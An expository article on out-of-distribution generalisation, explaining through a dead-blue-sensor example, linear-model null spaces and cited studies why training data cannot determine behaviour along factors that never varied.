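# Limits of out-of-distribution generalisation: why unseen environments can lie outside what training environments span

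## Environments, distribution shift and what counts as outside the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a trained model's ability to perform well on data from conditions that differ from its training conditions. A model needs this ability when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or a driverless car encounters weather that its makers never recorded. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. Models cope with many shifts, but the hardest are those for which the training data provide no guidance, and even a broken camera can cause such a shift.

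A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Suppose a camera's blue sensor is dead, so the blue number is always zero. An engineer uses its pictures to train a classifier to tell cups from bowls, and the classifier does very well. Then someone repairs the camera and photographs a blue cup. The training pictures don't determine what the classifier will do. It may have learned a rule that uses shape and ignores blue, or one that uses shape but gives the opposite answer whenever the blue number is above zero. The two rules agree on every training picture. Another million pictures from the broken camera could show more about how red and green relate to cups, but they would not distinguish the two rules, because the blue number would be zero in every one.

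### Environments and risk

To state exactly what is missing here, it helps to treat a set of conditions as a probability distribution. An environment $e$ (some authors say "domain") is one set of conditions under which data arise, represented by a distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The broken camera is one environment and the repaired camera is another. For text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task is the same but vocabulary and style differ. The risk of a predictor $f$ in an environment is its expected loss there:

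$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate in that environment.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, work with two collections of environments. The training set of environments, $E_{tr}$, supplies the data. The larger set $E_{all}$ contains every environment in which the model ought to work, including those in $E_{tr}$. Their goal is a predictor with low worst-case risk:

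$$R_{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in E_{all}} R_e(f)$$

Worst-case risk is a strict standard, because a model with a 1% error rate in ninety-nine environments and a 100% error rate in the hundredth has a worst-case risk of 100%.

The choice of which environments to include in $E_{all}$ therefore matters a great deal. Arjovsky and colleagues include every experimental condition, observable or hypothetical, even one in which the Sun has been switched off. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that a collection can be so large that no predictor could succeed, since it would contain environments with arbitrary labels. A collection that is too small may leave out the change that matters in use. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) explicitly treats the choice as an assumption about which test environments a model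 might meet. Somebody has to make that assumption using knowledge that is not in the training data, such as an engineer's knowledge that cameras get repaired.

### What ordinary training promises

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The learner pools the examples from all the training environments and looks for the predictor with the smallest average loss on them:

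$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The law of large numbers is the basic reason to expect a small loss on old examples to lead to a small loss on new ones. An average over many independent draws approaches the expected value under the distribution they came from. The usual guarantees extend this from one fixed predictor to every predictor the learner might pick, and give how many examples are enough.

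They all need the new examples to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Zhao calls this a contract between training and test, and writes the cost of breaking it as an extra term. If $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the distribution in use, then

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

More data from $P$ gives a better estimate of $R_P(f)$. The term $\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$ is the change in risk when the distribution shifts from $P$ to $Q$. Without an assumption connecting $Q$ to $P$, it can be as large as the loss allows.

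Researchers often arrange their data so that the training and test sets have similar distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but when researchers derived the popular MNIST dataset from NIST, they shuffled the examples so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling also discards the record of what changed from one writer to the next, which would help distinguish stable patterns from accidents of collection.

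### Four meanings of "outside"

The phrase "outside the training data" can mean at least four things when applied to a test input. To illustrate the differences, we can represent each image by its average red and average blue, as a point (red, blue). In this example, the training distribution produces only two points, $A = (1,1)$ and $B = (3,1)$, with equal probability. For now, blue is always 1 rather than 0.

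- The support is the set of inputs that can occur under the distribution. Here it is $A$ and $B$ and nothing else.
- The convex hull contains all mixtures of the points with non-negative weights that sum to one. Here it is the line segment from $A$ to $B$.
- The affine hull also requires weights that sum to one, but allows negative weights. That extends the segment to the whole horizontal line at blue = 1.
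- The span contains every vector that one can make by adding and scaling $A$ and $B$, with no condition on the weights. Here it is the entire plane.

Three test points show the gaps between these sets:

| Test point | Made from A and B as | Support | Convex hull | Affine hull | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | ½A + ½B | outside | inside | inside | inside |
| (5, 1) | −A + 2B | outside | outside | inside | inside |
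| (2, 4) | 5A − B | outside | outside | outside | inside |

The span is the whole plane, because $A$ and $B$ point in different directions from the origin. If the blue sensor is off, the training points become (1, 0) and (3, 0), and adding or scaling them always gives a blue coordinate of zero. The span is then only the horizontal axis, which is also the affine hull, and (2, 4) is outside all four sets.

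The blue axis is a missing direction, meaning a direction in input space along which the training data never vary. It was already missing when blue was fixed at 1, even though the training data then spanned the whole plane. Whether the span or the affine hull matters for a linear model depends on whether the model has a constant term.

Much of the published argument about extrapolation concerns the convex hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) defines a sample as interpolation if it falls within the convex hull of the training set, and as extrapolation otherwise. This definition is precise, but it counts both (5, 1) and (2, 4) as extrapolation, even though they seem to pose quite different problems for a learner. The point (5, 1) has more red than any training image, but red did vary in training, whereas (2, 4) has a change in blue, which did not vary.

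Whether an input counts as outside also depends on the space in which the hull is drawn. It can be drawn in pixel space, but Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, draws it around the activity of a network's last hidden layer, and argues that closeness to training examples matters more than membership of the hull. An image can be outside the hull in pixel space but inside it in learned features, so to call an input "outside" one must specify both the space and the set.

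### Factors that varied with the label and factors that never varied

A well-known illustration of failure under distribution shift is a thought experiment about cows and camels. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most training pictures of camels show desert. A network trained on them learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

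The landscape here is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a spurious correlation less formally as one that held in past data but shouldn't be counted on to continue unchanged.

The model meets something unfamiliar and gets it wrong in both the cow and blue-channel examples, but in the cow example the background varied in training. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one training environment and 90% in another. The remaining pictures show what cows look like without grass. The change from 80% to 90% is also evidence that the link between cows and grass is unstable. This second kind of evidence would be missing if the figure were 80% in both environments, a point Zhao also makes with a toy example. ERM on the pooled pictures may still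 rely on the background, but methods such as invariant risk minimisation are designed to use the evidence against doing so.

If each environment is treated as a point, hulls make the contrast exact. Suppose that two environments differ only in the proportion of cows on grass, which is 80% in the first and 90% in the second, and that all the other cows are on sand. Any mixture of the two has between 80% and 90% of its cows on grass. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also considers affine combinations, which allow negative weights. Nine times the first environment minus eight times the second has 9 × 80% − 8 × 90% = 0% of its cows on grass. The affine hull therefore includes an environment with every cow on sand, even though at most 20% are on sand in either original environment. Some combinations are not environments, because weights of −2 and 3, for example, would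 put 110% of the cows on grass and −10% on sand. No choice of weights can produce a cow in snow, because snow has a probability of zero in both environments and therefore in any weighted sum of them.

Several groups of researchers have used different names for roughly the same distinction, between features that are present in training and features that are missing from it. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates correlation shift, where a feature occurs in both the training and test environments but relates differently to the label, from diversity shift, where a feature occurs in only one of them. *Change is Hard* (2023) uses the term "attribute generalization" for the case where an attribute is missing in training and present at test.

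Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, have a category between the two, "low-data drift", where some values of an attribute are rare in training. More data of the same kind helps with rare values, because the rare examples accumulate, but not with absent ones, which the paper calls "unseen data shift". Even this is milder than the dead sensor, because the paper requires training to contain at least two values of the attribute. A model that has seen red and blue shapes, and has to name the shape of a green one, has had the chance to learn that colour can change while the shape stays the same. A model has no such chance with a factor that took a single value throughout training.

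Training data can lack a direction of variation even when every feature varies, if some features are perfectly correlated. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a training set containing only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. Shape and colour both vary, but always together, so the data contain no example of one changing while the other stays fixed. Similarly, in a training set of the points (1, 1) and (3, 3), each coordinate varies but the difference between them is always zero. If 80% or 90% of the cows in a training set stand on grass, the remaining examples still separate cow from grass, but at 100% the learner would have the same trouble as with a feature that never varies.

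The other complication is that what counts as a factor depends on how the data are described. The broken camera photographed red, green and yellow cups. If the pictures are described by hue, colour varied and blue is one more new colour, which makes this an ordinary unseen data shift, but if they are described by channel, the blue channel was constant. Both descriptions are true, and a learner that works with hues may well treat a blue cup differently from one that works with channels.

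### Invariance and inductive bias

One response to spurious features is to look for an invariant predictor, whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment considered. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables. A cause $X_1$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$; the target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$; and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ has a weight of 1 in both. The best linear prediction from $X_2$ has a weight of about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second, and this small difference shows that the relation is unstable. In an environment where someone sets $X_2$ to a million, $Y$ does not change, so the prediction from $X_2$ is off by nearly a million.

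Requiring invariance does not constrain how a predictor uses a factor that is constant across the training environments. For the usual losses, the condition of Arjovsky and colleagues is that whenever a value of the chosen features can occur in two environments, the expected label given that value must be the same in both. If the blue channel is always zero in training, the condition can be checked only at zero, so it allows both a rule that ignores blue and a rule that flips its answer when blue is nonzero.

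When several rules fit the training data equally well, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it prefers. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, the starting weights, the optimisation procedure and any earlier training. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a classifier of cats and dogs whose training images all happen to have a red top-left pixel. Given an image where that pixel is yellow, the classifier might swap its answers, and a network can represent the swapping rule nearly as easily as the intended one. Aaronson, Lee and Li add that nobody seriously expects this to happen. Most people therefore share a default, which seems to be a preference for simple rules.

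Simplicity is hard to define because it depends on the language used to describe a rule. Aaronson and colleagues trace this difficulty to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue after it, so every emerald examined so far has been grue as well as green. "Green" sounds simpler, but it would seem contrived to people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue until that date, green after it), since they could define "green" only by mentioning the date. The same applies to the classifier. If the swapping rule were shorter in some encoding, a learner using that encoding and biased towards short rules would swap cats and dogs as soon as the pixel turned yellow.

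## A linear model with one input that never varies

For a linear model, one can calculate exactly what the broken camera's pictures leave open, and also where ordinary training ends up. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an engineer describes each picture by its average red, green and blue, $x = (r, g, b)$, and wants to predict a number that in fact follows the rule

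$$y = 2r - g + 3b$$

The true weights are $w^* = (2, -1, 3)$. Red and green vary independently in the training pictures, but the blue sensor is dead, so $b = 0$ in all of them.

### Which weights the data leave open

Put the training inputs into a matrix $X$, one picture per row. The model's predictions for all of them are then $Xw$. Let $v$ be any vector with $Xv = 0$, which means that $v$ is at right angles to every training input. For any number $c$,

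$$X(w + cv) = Xw + c\,Xv = Xw$$

Adding any multiple of $v$ to the weights therefore leaves every training prediction unchanged, so the training loss stays the same whichever loss function the engineer chose. The set of all such vectors is the null space of $X$. With a dead blue sensor, it consists of the multiples of $(0, 0, 1)$, so the weights $(2, -1, c)$ fit the training pictures perfectly for every value of $c$.

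To see what this does to a new picture, split its input into a part inside the span of the training inputs and a part at right angles to the span, $x = x_{in} + x_{out}$. The error of a fitted model is

$$w^* \cdot x - w \cdot x = (w^* - w)\cdot x_{in} + (w^* - w)\cdot x_{out}$$

If the labels contain no noise and the model fits them exactly, then $w$ and $w^*$ give the same prediction for every training input, and hence for every combination of training inputs. The term with $x_{in}$ is zero, which leaves

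$$\text{error} = (w^* - w)\cdot x_{out}$$

The error depends on how wrong the weights are along the missing direction and how far the new input moves in that direction. With noisy labels, the $x_{in}$ term is no longer zero, but it shrinks as the training set grows, while the $x_{out}$ term does not.

Statisticians have long known this result as estimability. A prediction is estimable if every set of best-fitting weights gives the same answer. Lenth (2015), in *Estimability Tools for Package Developers*, cites the standard theorem that this happens exactly when the new input is a combination of the training inputs. In the documentation for the statistical language R, *Predict method for Linear Model Fits* warns that when the best-fitting weights are not unique, a prediction only makes sense if the new data lie in the same subspace as the original data.

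The theorem concerns a learner that considers all possible weights. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a linear classifier trained on data in which some inputs are always zero. The learner can't recover the weights on those inputs without prior information about them, but the same data are enough if all the weights are given and only the threshold is unknown. So whether the blue weight is identifiable depends on which rules the learner considers as well as on the pictures.

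### Where gradient descent leaves the blue weight

Although the data allow any blue weight, a training run has to finish with a particular one. Most training uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For one example with half the squared error as its loss, the gradient is the prediction error times the input, and a step of size $\alpha$ is

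$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,(w_t \cdot x_t - y_t)\,x_t$$

Each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. Every training input has $b = 0$, so no step can change the blue weight. The same holds for any missing direction $v$. Since $v \cdot x_t = 0$, the product $v \cdot w$ keeps its initial value throughout training. Averaging the gradient over a batch doesn't change this, because a sum of training inputs is still in their span. Using another common loss, such as cross-entropy, doesn't change it either. Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023) note in *GradOrth* that the loss affects only the number that multiplies the input.

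If the initial weights are $(0, 0, 0.5)$, training moves the red weight to 2 and the green weight to −1, and leaves the blue weight at 0.5. The model then makes no errors on the broken camera's pictures. After the repair, the engineer photographs something with the input $(1, 1, 1)$. The true value is $2 - 1 + 3 = 4$, but the model predicts $2 - 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. The error of 2.5 is the difference between the true blue weight of 3 and its initial value of 0.5, multiplied by the new picture's blue value of 1.

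Starting from zero gives $(2, -1, 0)$ instead. This is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data, since any nonzero blue weight would add length without improving the fit. Many other training methods also reach it. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) lists stochastic gradient descent, momentum, Nesterov's method and the conjugate gradient method. These methods all combine gradients with earlier weights, so they can't leave the span if they start inside it.

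Weight decay, a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ that engineers often add to the loss, removes the dependence on the starting point. The data do not affect the blue weight, so only the penalty changes it, and each step multiplies it by a constant slightly below one. If that constant is 0.999, an initial weight of 0.5 falls to about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.003 after 5,000. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general result that, with a small penalty, gradient descent from any starting point ends at a distance of order $\lambda$ from the minimum-norm solution.

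In this example, shrinking the blue weight to zero makes the prediction worse. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the model now outputs 1 rather than 1.5, when the truth is 4. There is still a case for zero if nothing is known about the missing weight. Suppose it is equally likely to be 3 or −3. A model with blue weight $c$ has an average squared error, at $b = 1$, of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(3-c)^2 + (-3-c)^2\right] = 9 + c^2$$

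which is smallest at $c = 0$. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, make a geometric version of this argument. In their model, a training input is the sum of a useful signal and a nuisance component at right angles to it, and the learner does not know which direction is the signal. For every possible signal there is a mirror-image one that would have produced the same input and label. Adding a component outside the span can lower the test error in one of these two worlds, but it raises the error by more in the other.

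The argument for zero assumes that opposite weights, such as 3 and −3, are equally likely. An engineer who knows that blue light tends to raise $y$ has no reason to assume this, and would do better to start from a positive weight or use a penalty that pulls the weight towards a positive value. Without such knowledge, zero is a sensible choice, but the pictures provide no evidence for it.

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, extend the calculation to other classes of functions and obtain a bound that involves no probability. They define a quantity $D$ from the functions that are zero at every training input, asking how large such a function of norm 1 can be on the test inputs. When the norm comes from an inner product, as ordinary length does, the mean squared test error of the minimum-norm solution is at most

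$$D^2 \times \left(\|w_{both}\|^2 - \|w_{train}\|^2\right)$$

where $w_{train}$ is the shortest solution that fits the training data and $w_{both}$ is the shortest that fits the test data as well. In the camera example, $D$ is the length of $x_{out}$, which is 1. The shortest solution for the training pictures is $(2, -1, 0)$, with a squared length of 5, and fitting the blue picture too requires $(2, -1, 3)$, with a squared length of 14. The bound is 9, which is also the actual squared error, $(4 - 1)^2$. Computing it requires the test label, so the engineer couldn't have used it beforehand to find the error. Without the label, one can calculate $D$ but still needs an assumption about how large the true weights might be.

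### A constant other than zero

Now suppose the blue sensor is stuck at 1 instead of 0, and the model has an intercept, a constant $c$ that it adds to every prediction. Blue and the intercept together contribute $w_b b + c$, which is $w_b + c$ in every training picture. The true rule requires this sum to be 3. The values of $w_b$ and $c$ could be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 100 and −97, so only their sum is identifiable.

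The intercept behaves like the weight on an extra input that is always 1. The blue input is also always 1 in training, so each gradient step changes the blue weight and the intercept by equal amounts. If both start at zero, they reach their sum of 3 at 1.5 each. When the sensor starts working and records $b = 2$, they contribute $1.5 \times 2 + 1.5 = 4.5$ instead of the true 6. At $b = 0$, they contribute 1.5 instead of 0.

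Without an intercept, fitting the same pictures would give a blue weight of exactly 3. This is the case from the four meanings of "outside" where fixing blue at 1 let the training points span the whole plane. But this answer depends on the assumption that $y$ is zero when every input is zero. If the true rule were $y = 2r - g + b + 2$, every training label would be the same and the fitted blue weight would still be 3. At $b = 2$, blue would contribute 6 to the model's prediction, while blue and the constant together contribute 4 under the true rule.

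Even the equal split between the blue weight and the intercept comes from choices that seem unrelated to blue. The table shows four versions of a model with only a blue weight and an intercept, trained from zero on pictures whose label is always 3. All four fit the training data perfectly. The last column gives each version's output when blue doubles, where the true value is 6.

| How the engineer trains the model | Blue weight | Intercept | Output when blue doubles |
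|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, blue recorded as 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Removes the constant input first | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient descent, blue recorded as 10 | 0.297 | 0.030 | 5.97 |
| AdaGrad or Adam, blue recorded as 10 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 5.73 |

Removing constant inputs is a standard step in data preparation. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_selection.VarianceThreshold* drops every feature that has the same value in all samples, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Recording blue on a scale ten times finer makes its gradient ten times larger than the intercept's, so nearly all the effect is attributed to blue. This is close to the truth here, but it would be badly wrong if the effect came from the intercept.

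AdaGrad and Adam are adaptive methods that rescale the step for each weight using the size of its past gradients. They can't move the weight of an input that is always zero, because its gradient is always zero. But when a missing direction involves several inputs, rescaling can take the weights out of the span. The last row uses a result from Wilson and colleagues, who prove that in certain problems these methods reach a solution whose nonzero weights all have the same size.

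Wilson and colleagues also construct an example where this causes serious errors. One feature equals the label, which is 1 or −1, two features are always 1, and every other feature that occurs appears in only one training example. Both kinds of method fit the training set perfectly. The adaptive methods give the informative feature and the two constant ones the same positive weight, so the constants outweigh the informative feature when it is −1, and the model labels every new example positive. Ordinary gradient descent labels every new example correctly if the training set has more than a third as many positive examples as negative ones. The two models can disagree on new examples because these lack the individual features of the training examples and therefore lie outside the training span.

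### An input that hardly varies

Real sensors are rarely stuck at exactly one value. Suppose that blue varies a little, independently of red and green, and that the labels contain noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The usual formula for linear regression gives the standard error of the blue weight, its typical distance from the true value, as roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n} \times sd(b)}$$

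where $n$ is the number of pictures and $sd(b)$ is the standard deviation of blue in training. With $\sigma = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $sd(b) = 0.01$, the standard error is $1 / (100 \times 0.01) = 1$. An estimate of a true weight of 3 could easily come out at 2 or 4, and might well be 1.5 or 4.5, even with ten thousand examples.

The standard deviation of $b$ is 0.01 if, for example, one picture in 10,000 has $b = 1$ and the rest have $b = 0$. The blue weight then depends almost entirely on the label of that one picture, so all the noise in that label passes into the weight. With a hundred blue pictures in the 10,000, the standard error would be about 0.1. Reaching the same precision with only one blue picture per 10,000 would take a million pictures. If $b$ had a standard deviation of 1, a hundred pictures would be enough.

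Chen and colleagues use addition to illustrate the difference between a little variation and none. A model trained only on three-digit additions may ignore every digit after the third, but a few five-digit examples force it to process the later ones. They use this to explain earlier findings that a small fraction of long examples in training can greatly improve performance on long problems.

These estimates assume that training runs until it reaches the best-fitting weights, but gradient descent approaches them slowly along directions in which the inputs vary little. If blue averages zero and is uncorrelated with the other inputs, each full pass of gradient descent on half the mean squared error multiplies the error in the blue weight by $1 - \alpha \times sd(b)^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $sd(b) = 0.01$, that is 0.99999, so 99% of the initial error remains after a thousand steps. Weight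 decay causes a similar problem, since a penalty of $0.01\|w\|^2$ added to the mean squared error would pull a true weight of 3 down to about 0.03. In both cases, the trained model treats the nearly constant input much as it would a constant one.

Directions with little variation are common in image data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 directions in pixel space account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs contain 3,072 numbers each. In MNIST, which has 784 numbers per handwritten digit, 86 directions account for the same share.

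### Inputs that always move together

An engineer who checks inputs one at a time would find a dead sensor immediately but could easily miss two perfectly correlated inputs. Suppose red and green are equal in every training picture, and blue is off. The vector $v = (1, -1, 0)$ is at right angles to every training input. On these pictures, the true rule $2r - g$ gives the same labels as $0.5r + 0.5g$, which is the rule gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. Both rules give 2 at $r = g = 2$, but at $r = 2$, $g = 0$ the true label is 4 and the model predicts 1.

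Lenth gives a less obvious example with four inputs, where $x_3 = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $x_4 = x_2 - x_1 + 4$ in all the training data. He fitted the same linear model twice in R, and only changed the order of the inputs. R dropped the last two inputs each time as redundant, so the two fits had different weights but identical predictions on the training data. On new inputs they gave these predictions:

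| New input $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ | Each value within its training range? | Both relations hold? | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 14, 0) | no | yes | 23 | 23 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | yes | no | 5 | −19 |
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | yes | no | 8 | 14 |
| (6, 2, 14, 4) | no | no | 23 | 47 |

The fits give the same prediction at $(6, 2, 14, 0)$, even though $x_1$ never went above 4 in training. Their predictions differ by 24 at the origin, where every input is well within its training range. Checking each input's range separately would therefore flag the first point unnecessarily and miss the disagreement at the origin.

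Something similar can happen with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares two directions in that activity. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other works for affirmative statements but gives reversed answers for negated ones. If a probe's training set contained only affirmative statements, the signals along the two directions would always vary together, and the probe could not learn from the labels which to use. In the model's early layers, the direction that reverses is stronger. At layer 7, it accounts for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, against about 0.1 for the other. A probe that favoured the stronger signal there would classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

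### Harmless, noisy and systematic errors

How much a missing direction matters depends on the true and learned weights along it. In the dead sensor example, suppose first that blue has no effect on $y$, so its true weight is zero. If initialisation or weight decay makes the learned weight zero too, the model handles blue pictures perfectly, but only by luck, because the training data contained no evidence that blue was irrelevant.

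If blue is irrelevant and its weight keeps a random initial value, that weight adds noise to predictions for blue pictures. An engineer could reduce this noise by training several models from different random starting points and averaging their outputs, or remove it with weight decay. The noise can be large when many inputs never varied in training. Ten thousand irrelevant inputs that all switch from 0 to 1, each with an independent random weight of standard deviation 0.1, add noise with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$. Melamed and colleagues show that leftover initial weights also make certain nonlinear networks sensitive to changes outside the span of their training data.

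If blue does affect $y$, the error is systematic. With a true weight of 3 and initial weights that average zero, the average prediction is too low by $3b$, however many models the engineer averages. Weight decay removes the random scatter but not this bias. The bias would shrink only if the starting point or penalty reflected some knowledge about blue, or if the engineer added pictures in which blue varies.

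If the engineer compares several models trained from different random weights, their predictions for a blue picture will differ, which is at least a sign of trouble. Models initialised at zero will all make the same prediction, whether blue is irrelevant or has a true weight of 3.

### Why a held-out set does not reveal the problem

The standard check on a trained model is to hold some data back from training and measure the error on them. If those data come from the same broken camera, $b = 0$ in the held-out pictures too, so $x_{out}$ is zero and the weights' error along the missing direction is multiplied by zero. The weights $(2, -1, 0)$, $(2, -1, 3)$ and $(2, -1, -500)$ all get the same held-out score. A larger held-out set doesn't separate them, and neither does cross-validation, which repeats the check with different parts of the same data. An engineer who uses held-out error to choose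 a learning rate or a penalty learns nothing about which choice will handle blue better.

If blue varies slightly, a wrong blue weight raises the held-out error by an amount that is very hard to detect. Suppose the weight is wrong by 2 and blue has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. This adds $(2 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.0004$ to a mean squared error of about 1, while chance alone moves that score by around 0.014 on ten thousand held-out pictures. On a picture with $b = 1$, the same wrong weight adds 4 to the expected squared error.

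Climate modelling provides a real example of inputs that moved together in training and caused errors that held-out tests did not reveal. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, studied the Ai2 Climate Emulator, a neural network that imitates a much slower physics-based model. Two earlier versions had learned from simulations in which warmer seas came with more carbon dioxide. The correlation was not perfect and the network is not linear, so the algebra above applies only as an analogy. One version did well on historical periods held out of training, but when its developers warmed the sea surface everywhere by 4 degrees and left carbon dioxide unchanged, it predicted that the land would cool. The other was trained on climates with one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide concentration, and gave accurate results for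 three times. But when the concentration quadrupled abruptly, its atmosphere changed almost immediately to the state it should have reached only after the ocean had warmed.

Clark and colleagues then ran nine five-year physics simulations in which the sea warmed by one degree a year while the carbon dioxide concentration changed at random every 30 days. A new emulator, trained on these and some of the older simulations, passed both tests with about 25% fewer training samples than either predecessor. They had also changed the network's design, but the new design could not accurately separate the two effects when trained without the simulations with random carbon dioxide.

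## The argument that training must cover the possible environments, premise by premise

The dead blue sensor is one case of a general argument about what training has to cover. The argument has four premises:

1. The environments that a model meets later can vary in some factor.
2. That factor was constant in every training environment.
3. Several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree once the factor changes.
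4. Nothing besides the data picks out the right rule.

Therefore, nothing guarantees that the model will succeed in the new environment. It may still succeed by luck. For example, a model that ignores blue will succeed if blue happens to be irrelevant there.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. *ExpEvolve* (2026), a paper on agents that search for good programs, includes a proof of a strong version of the argument. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same data in the training environment but have different right answers in the target environment. The learner starts with the same information in both worlds, so its first experiment has the same distribution, and so does the result. The same then holds for every later experiment and for the final output. For example, the question might be whether a blue object is a cup, where the answer is yes in the first world and no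 in the second. A learner that answers yes with probability $q$ in the first world also does so in the second, so its error rates are $1-q$ and $q$, and at least one of them is 50% or more. The learner chooses its own experiments in this proof, so active exploration doesn't help if it all happens in the training environment.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

### Whether the factor will ever change

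For some systems the first premise is false. If nobody ever repairs the camera, blue stays at zero and the blue weight never matters. Requiring a model to do well in every possible environment can also be too strict. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that, without structural assumptions about how the data arise, no algorithm can do well uniformly over all possible changes of environment. If every learner fails that test, we learn little about a particular model from its failure.

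The argument needs only one factor that affects the answer and has a realistic chance of changing. That chance depends on the system. An engineer might reasonably dismiss it for a camera in a sealed factory unit, but it is harder to dismiss for a language model that millions of people use for different purposes. The forum post *whack a mole generalisation resistance could be facilitated* presents its author's understanding that AI companies train mainly on curated sets of tasks and make little effort to cover the situations in which people will use the models, so they largely rely on favourable generalisation.

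### Rare factors and constant factors

Perhaps nothing is exactly constant in a large dataset. A few blue pictures may have slipped in from another camera, for example. Aaronson and colleagues use the weight ratio to work out how much a few such examples help. For every event with probability at least $\epsilon$ in use, they divide its probability in training by its probability in use. The weight ratio $r$ is the smallest result. If $r$ is above zero, the standard guarantee for a learner that fits its training data still holds, but needs roughly $1/r$ times as many examples.

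Suppose one in 10,000 training pictures is blue, compared with half the pictures in use, and the blue pictures are otherwise alike in both. The weight ratio is then $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the guarantee needs about 5,000 times as many examples. If no training picture is blue, the ratio is zero and no number of examples is enough. The objection is therefore right about rare factors, given enough extra examples, but some factors are absent from training altogether.

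### How the description decides what is constant

The second premise also depends on how the data are described, since the blue channel was constant in the broken camera's pictures but hue varied. Hue, saturation and brightness together can describe a colour in place of red, green and blue. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Brightness is the largest of the three channel values. Saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest values divided by the largest, so it is 1 for a vivid colour and 0 for grey.

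| Colour | Red, green, blue | Hue | Saturation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (in training) | 1, 1, 0 | 60° | 1 | 1 |
| Dark green (in training) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue (new) | 0, 0, 1 | 240° | 1 | 1 |
| Pink (new) | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0° | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grey (new) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | none | 0 | 0.5 |

With a dead blue sensor, the smallest channel value is always zero, so every colour except black has a saturation of 1. Hue varies between 0° and 120°, and brightness also varies. Saturation is therefore the missing direction in this description. A vivid blue still has a saturation of 1, but its hue is outside the training range. Pink has a hue and a brightness that both occurred in training, but its saturation is below 1. An engineer who recorded only hue and brightness would find no constant factor.

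This doesn't provide any information about blue. A linear model that scores objects by hue will output a score for blue, which is at 240°, but hue is a circle, so 240° is the same colour as −120°. If the model has learned a score of 0.01 per degree, blue gets 2.4 or −1.2 depending on which number the engineer uses.

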